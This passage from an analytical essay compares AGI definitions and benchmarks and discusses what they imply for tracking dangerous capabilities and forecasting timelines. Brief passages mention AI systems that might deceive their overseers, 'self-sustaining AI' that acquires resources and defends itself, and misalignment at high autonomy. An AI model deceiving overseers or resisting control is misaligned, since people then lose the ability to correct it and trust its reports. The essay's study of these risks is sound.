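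Most well-educated adults would not score 100% either. Few can solve competition geometry problems, and none can, without equipment, produce a short video of a bear catching a fish, one of the examples under visual processing. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a full score represents mastery of every tested area, which is well beyond having a degree, and that different graders may reach different totals. This flexibility makes the test harder for developers to train for than a fixed dataset, but it also makes scores harder for others to reproduce.

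### How much of the score is about learning?

Chollet's whole measure is about learning, while the AGI score tests learning mainly through about 15 of its 100 points: ten for memory storage, four for induction and one for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card game in which the player sorts cards by a hidden rule, is told only "right" or "wrong", and must notice when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues list the ARC-AGI puzzles as related to the induction test and ARC-AGI-3 as related to the card game.

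Hendrycks et al. assign 20 points to knowledge and mathematics together, regardless of how a system acquired them. A model that needed every textbook in existence to pass the science exams gets the same marks as one that needed ten. Chollet's formula would give the first model a lower score because it needed more priors or experience.

The memory tests are closer to Chollet's idea. The grader presents a story or a word list and then tests recall without further practice, so every system gets the same small amount of experience. But the tests mostly cover facts and instructions. Even when a system has to learn a made-up cipher, the grader explains how it works. Only the card game, worth one point, requires a system to improve by trial and error.

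Critics are therefore largely right that the score leaves out data efficiency, meaning how few examples a system needs to become good at something. A system could remember every lesson perfectly and still need ten thousand lessons to learn the board game. The test pays a little more attention to generalisation, since graders are supposed to rephrase questions or substitute similar ones. That will expose memorised answers, but it won't reveal that a developer has trained a model on every variety of a task.

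### A score of 90% with no memory

Hendrycks and colleagues note that their own total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall with a zero for long-term memory storage, and it would then have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its performance. Adding up ten scores fits that comparison badly, because a system can get a high total while lacking one of the ten abilities.

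Two other rules would give the example very different overall scores. The minimum is the lowest of the ten results. The geometric mean is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the overall score zero. In the table, each ability is scored from 0 to 100%, and the system scores 100% on everything except memory storage.

| Memory storage | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
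| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The geometric mean is very sensitive near zero. If the system passed a one-point memory test, such as recalling short texts word for word, its score would jump from 0% to 79%.

The geometric mean of GPT-5's results is zero, but Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, reports 16% because his formula replaces a zero with one millionth. Using one thousandth instead would give about 31%. His preferred measure averages over a range of rules, from the ordinary average to ones stricter than the geometric mean, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. To support this measure, he points out that GPT-5 Pro scored a similar 18% on ARC-AGI-2. A competition entry has since scored over 91% on that test, with no sign that it has a balanced set of abilities, so the match looks like a coincidence.

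All the rules give the same result at 100%, the only score that counts as AGI under the definition. The choice between them matters for forecasts and for claims about how close a system is to AGI, such as Khoja and Hiscott's claim that GPT-5 was roughly halfway. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. As the table shows, a system could score 95% while failing half of the memory tests.

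For most purposes the full profile is more useful than any total, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting it. For judging whether a system is ready to replace a person in every area, the minimum score is a better single number than the total, because a system can have a high total while lacking an ability entirely.

### Are equal weights arbitrary?

Reynolds objects that weighting the abilities equally is itself a strong claim. He argues that speed and memory shouldn't count the same, because a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. He suggests weights based partly on how closely each ability is related to *g* in people, such as 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed.

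Reynolds's weights don't fix the problem he starts from, because they give memory storage only 7%. A system that scored zero on memory storage and perfectly on everything else would rise from 90% to 93%, and GPT-5 would rise from 57% to about 64%. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative, and others would do better. But any average with modest weights will let a system offset a zero in one ability with high scores in others.

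Hendrycks and colleagues defend equal weights by arguing that nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. Reasoning tests predict how people do on other mental tests, but that relationship may not hold for AI. This is a good reason not to copy weights from human data, but it doesn't show that 10% each is right, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that CHC theory came from research that had nothing to do with AI, while Hendrycks and colleagues chose the adapted tests, the weights and the rule for adding up the scores. The theory's standing among psychologists therefore doesn't carry over to the figure of 57%.

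### Human tests, machine test-takers

A psychologist who gives someone a Raven's puzzle can safely assume that the person sees the shapes, but giving a model the puzzle as a picture partly tests its vision. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on such puzzles when they got them in words instead of pictures, and then did better than most people. An engineer also found that enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic made models do much worse.

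GPT-5 therefore lost points for the same weakness several times. It lost six in visual processing, three in visual working memory and probably two on the picture puzzles. That makes eleven, more than the ten it lost for having no long-term memory.

Chollet's point about chess raises a more serious worry about exams. A model that has practised on thousands of similar physics papers may pass without the wider knowledge that a pass indicates in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they usually treat a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for passing a task, and that they read the Raven's result as a measure of induction alone, with no implications for overall intelligence. This reply works where the test directly exercises the ability, as with mental arithmetic, but where an exam stands for a whole subject, whether it works depends on how thoroughly the grader checks the model's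 knowledge.

### Do workarounds count?

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, although a chatbot can refer back to earlier remarks within a session. It can do so because its context window, the material it can take in at one time, holds a great deal of text. Hendrycks and colleagues call using the context window in place of memory a "capability contortion", in which a strength covers for a serious weakness. Programmers load a whole codebase into the context window because the model can't learn it permanently, and developers attach a search tool because the model can't reliably recall facts. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts are expensive and aren't enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

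Still, it seems odd to record a failure if the task gets done. People rely on diaries and filing cabinets, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. The framework also penalizes only some workarounds. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which lets the model write out long reasoning before it answers. That too uses fluency with text to make up for a weakness at solving problems directly.

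The earlier distinction between ARC-AGI-3 harnesses also applies here. A memory test should exclude a search engine, which supplies outside knowledge, but not a file of notes that the system wrote itself. If a system with such a file still applies a client's preferences correctly after a month and thousands of other notes, it has remembered them in every sense that matters to the client, and the remaining objection is to the resources this takes. The test instructions ban "external tools" but leave unclear whether a built-in notes file counts as one. Graders could report scores with and without the file, and lengthen the delay to see whether the workaround eventually fails.

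### DeepMind's 2026 framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind, instead proposes testing the whole system, including anything built into it, and giving the human comparison group the same tools. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) admit that this can spoil a test. For example, if a system is allowed to search the internet for historical events, the result no longer measures its memory. They leave such cases to the designers of each test.

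Burnell and colleagues' framework has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Knowledge of the world is now part of memory, and mathematics no longer makes up a tenth of the test on its own. Learning is a separate faculty that includes learning from rewards, observation and practice. This is much closer to what Chollet wanted to measure, although the framework does not adjust for the training a system had beforehand.

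They criticise earlier benchmarks, citing Chollet's and Hendrycks et al.'s, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. The criticism about coverage is true of ARC-AGI, which never aimed to cover everything. It is also partly true of the AGI score, which has no separate section for attention or metacognition and gives only two points to understanding what other people think. The criticism about human comparisons applies more to the AGI score, whose human standards come from a mix of exams and benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared the same month, did have human testers, but ten people per game are not a representative sample.

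DeepMind plans to give hidden tasks, checked by an independent third party, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system's result for each faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms. This standard is easier than the one in the 2023 levels, which compared systems only with adults who had the relevant skill.

Burnell and colleagues don't add the ten results together. In their view, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. This is in effect the minimum rule, so the 90% system with no memory would fail.

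So far the framework is a plan for a test. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate for such a test. To fill the largest gaps, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a $200,000 contest on the data science platform Kaggle for new tests of five faculties: metacognition, attention, executive functions, social cognition and learning. Submissions were due by 16 April, and results were promised for 1 June.

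## What the definitions imply for tracking dangerous capabilities and forecasting

GPT-5 is the newest model with an official AGI score, so it is the easiest to judge by every definition. The first row of the table uses a standard that is common in public argument but looser than any of the published definitions. Under this standard, a system is AGI if it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks.

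| Standard | Evidence | Verdict on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Beats a well-educated adult at many tasks | full marks for reading, writing and mathematics in Hendrycks et al. | AGI, if those tasks are enough |
| Hendrycks et al. | 57%, with zero for memory storage | not AGI |
| "Levels of AGI" | no public system rated Competent in September 2025 | not yet Competent |
| Chollet's tests | GPT-5 Pro solved 18% of ARC-AGI-2 | not AGI |
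| OpenAI's charter | best agent of late 2025 passed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index | not AGI |

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones reconstructs the loose standard from the debates of 2023–2025 and tests it on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The systems of that time count as AGI only under a definition based on task performance, and only if the person making the claim picks the tasks. They don't qualify under DeepMind's levels, the psychometric definition or Chollet's definition. Aguilera Briones leaves the economic definition undecided for lack of evidence on whether AI can replace workers, but the Remote Labor Index provides some. An agent that fails 97 of every 100 freelance projects doesn't outperform humans at most paid work.

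Aguilera Briones did all the grouping and scoring alone. The disagreement between definitions is also unsurprising, since they measure different things. The paper's argument that a definition has to suit its purpose is more useful. A forecaster needs a definition tied to a measurable trend. Someone deciding when to impose safety measures needs one that triggers early, even if it produces false alarms. A contract needs a rule that independent judges would apply consistently. There is no reason to expect one definition to meet all three needs well.

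The verdicts also change at different speeds. In ARC Prize's results, GPT-6 Astra scores 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3, yet it passed only about a fifth of the freelance projects. GPT-5 did poorly on Chollet's tests, which are now the most favourable evidence for its successor. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, and it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the psychometric definition, agreed, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world.

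### Harm without AGI

A well-educated adult can't make a new pathogen or shut down a power grid. A system could therefore score 100% on Hendrycks et al.'s test and be unable to do either, while another system could do one of them and fail most of the test. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly define AGI as one of seven kinds of advanced AI:

| Kind | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
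| Cyberwarfare AI | plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Self-sustaining AI | keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself |
| AGI | match a well-educated adult's range and depth of cognitive skill |
| Recursive AI | do all the work of creating much more advanced AI, without human input |
| Superintelligence | greatly exceed people in almost every domain |
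| Replacement AI | do almost all tasks better and more cheaply, making human labour obsolete |

Pandemic AI, cyberwarfare AI, self-sustaining AI and recursive AI could each arrive before or after AGI. METR also expects that systems short of AGI could cause severe harm, though to a lesser degree. Its briefing cites a 2024 OpenAI test in which a model's plans for chemical and biological weapons were rated above experts' plans 72% of the time. A good plan is still far from a weapon, which also requires materials and laboratory skill, but the model tested was older and weaker than GPT-5.

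Morris and colleagues link risks to their levels more closely. They expect most harm below Expert AGI to come from people misusing AI. Expert AGI brings large-scale job losses, and a system at the Exceptional level or above might deceive the people overseeing it. Some risks fall as systems improve, because more capable systems make fewer mistakes.

"Levels of AGI" treats autonomy separately from capability because a more capable system makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much control to give it.

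| Autonomy level | Division of work | Likely from | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | a person does everything | – | those that exist already |
| 1: Tool | a person automates routine parts of a task | Competent narrow AI | loss of skills, disrupted industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | over-trust, radicalisation, manipulation |
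| 3: Collaborator | a person and an AI share goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads and a person guides or helps it | Expert AGI | mass job losses, loss of purpose |
| 5: Agent | AI works alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | misalignment (AI pursuing goals nobody intended), concentrated power |

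Autonomy has arrived earlier than this table suggests. Agents tested on the Remote Labor Index already take projects from the client's brief to the finished files on their own, even though DeepMind doesn't yet rate any system as Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues partly allow for this, because they expect uneven skills to make higher autonomy possible for particular tasks. But their top autonomy level assumes a system that can be trusted without constant supervision, and people can hand over work before they have one. Waiting for Exceptional AGI before worrying about misalignment would therefore be a mistake.

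Morris and colleagues also warn that the order in which a system acquires skills matters. For example, a system that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning may be dangerous. A single score or level doesn't show this order. They lean towards including dangerous skills in an AGI benchmark because most of these skills also have good uses, but they acknowledge that a public test could help someone train a model to be harmful.

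The large companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds by specific capability, and none made them depend on a model being AGI. Anthropic's 2023 policy assigned models to safety levels according to the dangerous things they could do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated models on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels" in similar areas. *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?* (Ganglani, 2026), written when Astra came out, discussed the model's "Critical" cyber rating separately from the question in the title. The thresholds for AI research come closest to a threshold for general capability. One of Anthropic's in 2025 was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at the company, which requires a wide range of skills and is a step towards recursive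 self-improvement.

### What Chollet's definition implies about danger

Chollet's definition has two implications for safety testing, although both are inferences and not arguments he makes in the 2019 paper or in *ARC-AGI-3*.

A system that learns poorly can still be dangerous if training has given it enough skill. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, today's reasoning models can automate any field where they have enough knowledge and a computer can check exactly whether an answer is right. Hacking meets both conditions, because models have trained on enormous amounts of code and a computer can check whether an attack on a test machine got in. Training a model heavily on programming may therefore also give it hacking skill. Biology fits less well, because experiments are slow and most results can't be checked automatically. In either field, a low score for learning efficiency doesn't show that a system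 lacks dangerous skill, since the skill may have come from training.

An efficient learner can also gain skills after its safety test. ARC Prize gave Astra a place to write and run code while it played a maze game. Astra first wrote a program for navigation, then added rules for combat, and finally a model of the moving patrols. A system that learns this quickly might fail to break into an unfamiliar network during an hour-long safety test, then work out how to do it within two days.

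A model that retains nothing between sessions can't build on what it learned in earlier ones unless it can keep notes. Memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero, therefore matters more to safety testers than its 10% weight in the AGI score suggests. The more a system can retain, the sooner its test results go out of date. Testers could let a model practise with notes and tools before they score it, and test it again during deployment.

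### Claude Mythos Preview and the near-zero scores

In spring 2026, a model with alarming hacking skill appeared while AI systems were still failing ARC-AGI-3. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and shared it only with selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The verified record was only 1.5% on 30 June, according to Seth Karten's *Continual Harness*.

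The low scores belong to other models, and ARC Prize seems not to have published one for Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview is a less clear case of dangerous skill without efficient learning than it appears. If it had a verified score by the end of June, that score was at most 1.5%.

The public model closest to Mythos Preview is Claude Fable 5, released in June. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes it as the first public model of the Mythos class, with added guardrails for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. ARC Prize's results don't include an ARC-AGI-3 score for it either, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that, according to ARC Prize, "Fable-class" models reached around 20%. If Mythos Preview would have scored similarly, the model that worried Anthropic was also much better at learning than its rivals.

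The harness explains part of the low scores. On the public games, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing its memory settings. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair, provided they are available to everyone and not made for the test. But a similar tripling would still leave GPT-5.5 below 2%. The effect could have been larger for some models, since Astra's score at low reasoning effort rose from 17.5% to 98% when it could keep its reasoning.

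In 160 replays from the spring, ARC Prize also found weaknesses that memory settings don't obviously explain. The models mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Breakout, and often noticed what a button did without working out what it was for. They also finished levels without applying what they had learned to the next one, but that would be expected if the harness deleted their reasoning after every move.

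The near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 did not indicate that a model with dangerous hacking skill was coming, but this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview itself learned poorly.

### How wording moves a forecast

A change of wording can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Jobs are made of tasks, so machines that reached the first milestone could also do every job. The researchers still put full automation 69 years later, presumably because people imagine something different when asked about whole occupations.

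Newer forecasts also use different milestones:

| Forecaster | Exact milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, polled April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | likely in 2027, without a major deliberate slowdown |
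| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Adam Khoja, 2025 | a company releases a model with an AGI score above 95% | 50% chance by the end of 2028 |

The Forecasting Research Institute published its results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. (Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events.) The AI Futures Project's dates come from its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

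Wording explains little of the gap between these two forecasts. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is a higher standard than beating 90th-percentile professionals, yet the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds of happening before 2028. The word "every" makes the panel's milestone depend on the hardest occupation, which could add some years, but probably not twenty. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, especially whether it will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that this is already happening at one company. That is weak evidence for such an early date, though the panel answered half a year earlier and couldn't account for progress since then.

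### Which measures can be extrapolated?

The AGI score is the worst basis for a forecast because it has only two data points, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between them, and at that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029. But the scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't rise at all. If each ability instead continued on its own trend, those three would stay where they are and the total would never reach 100%. Two data points aren't enough to tell which extrapolation is better.

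METR's time horizon is much more suitable. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, a little over four doublings away, so the horizon would reach that length in early 2028 if the trend continued.

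That would still not be AGI by METR's own definition. The tasks are mostly software, and a worker who fails half of all projects is not an expert. The Center for AI Safety found that longer freelance projects were no harder for AI agents, which is another reason to doubt that the trend applies to other kinds of work. The time horizon is a good guide to when AI could do long software projects, including AI research, but not to when it could do everything else.

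ARC-AGI-3 scores are hard to extrapolate because the Foundation's scoring method can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. Suppose a system can finish every level but needs 16 times as many actions as a person, and it halves that number every three months. The Foundation stops a run at five times the human count, so the system scores zero at 16 times and again at eight. It then scores about 6% at four times, 25% at twice and 100% when it matches people.

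Real models changed even more abruptly. ARC Prize found that once a model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected an efficiency gap between people and AI to remain even after models could finish the games.

Some of the rise may also come from developers training for this kind of game. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, but improved far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the gap didn't rule out a broader improvement, and Ning later agreed that the model had improved more broadly, though by less.

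Astra's results on broader measures were also mixed. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks ranked Astra first, while Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol.

Chollet has nevertheless changed his forecast in response to these results. In March 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on the games, his interview on the podcast Lightcone included a segment called "AGI by 2030?". After Astra's release in September, Pixel Magazine reported that he considered progress twice as fast as he had predicted and that he had brought his AGI forecast forward. It is reasonable to treat Astra's score as evidence about the speed of progress, though not as proof of AGI. But his 2019 definition sets no threshold and nobody can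 calculate his formula, so deciding whether his forecast was right will require judgement.
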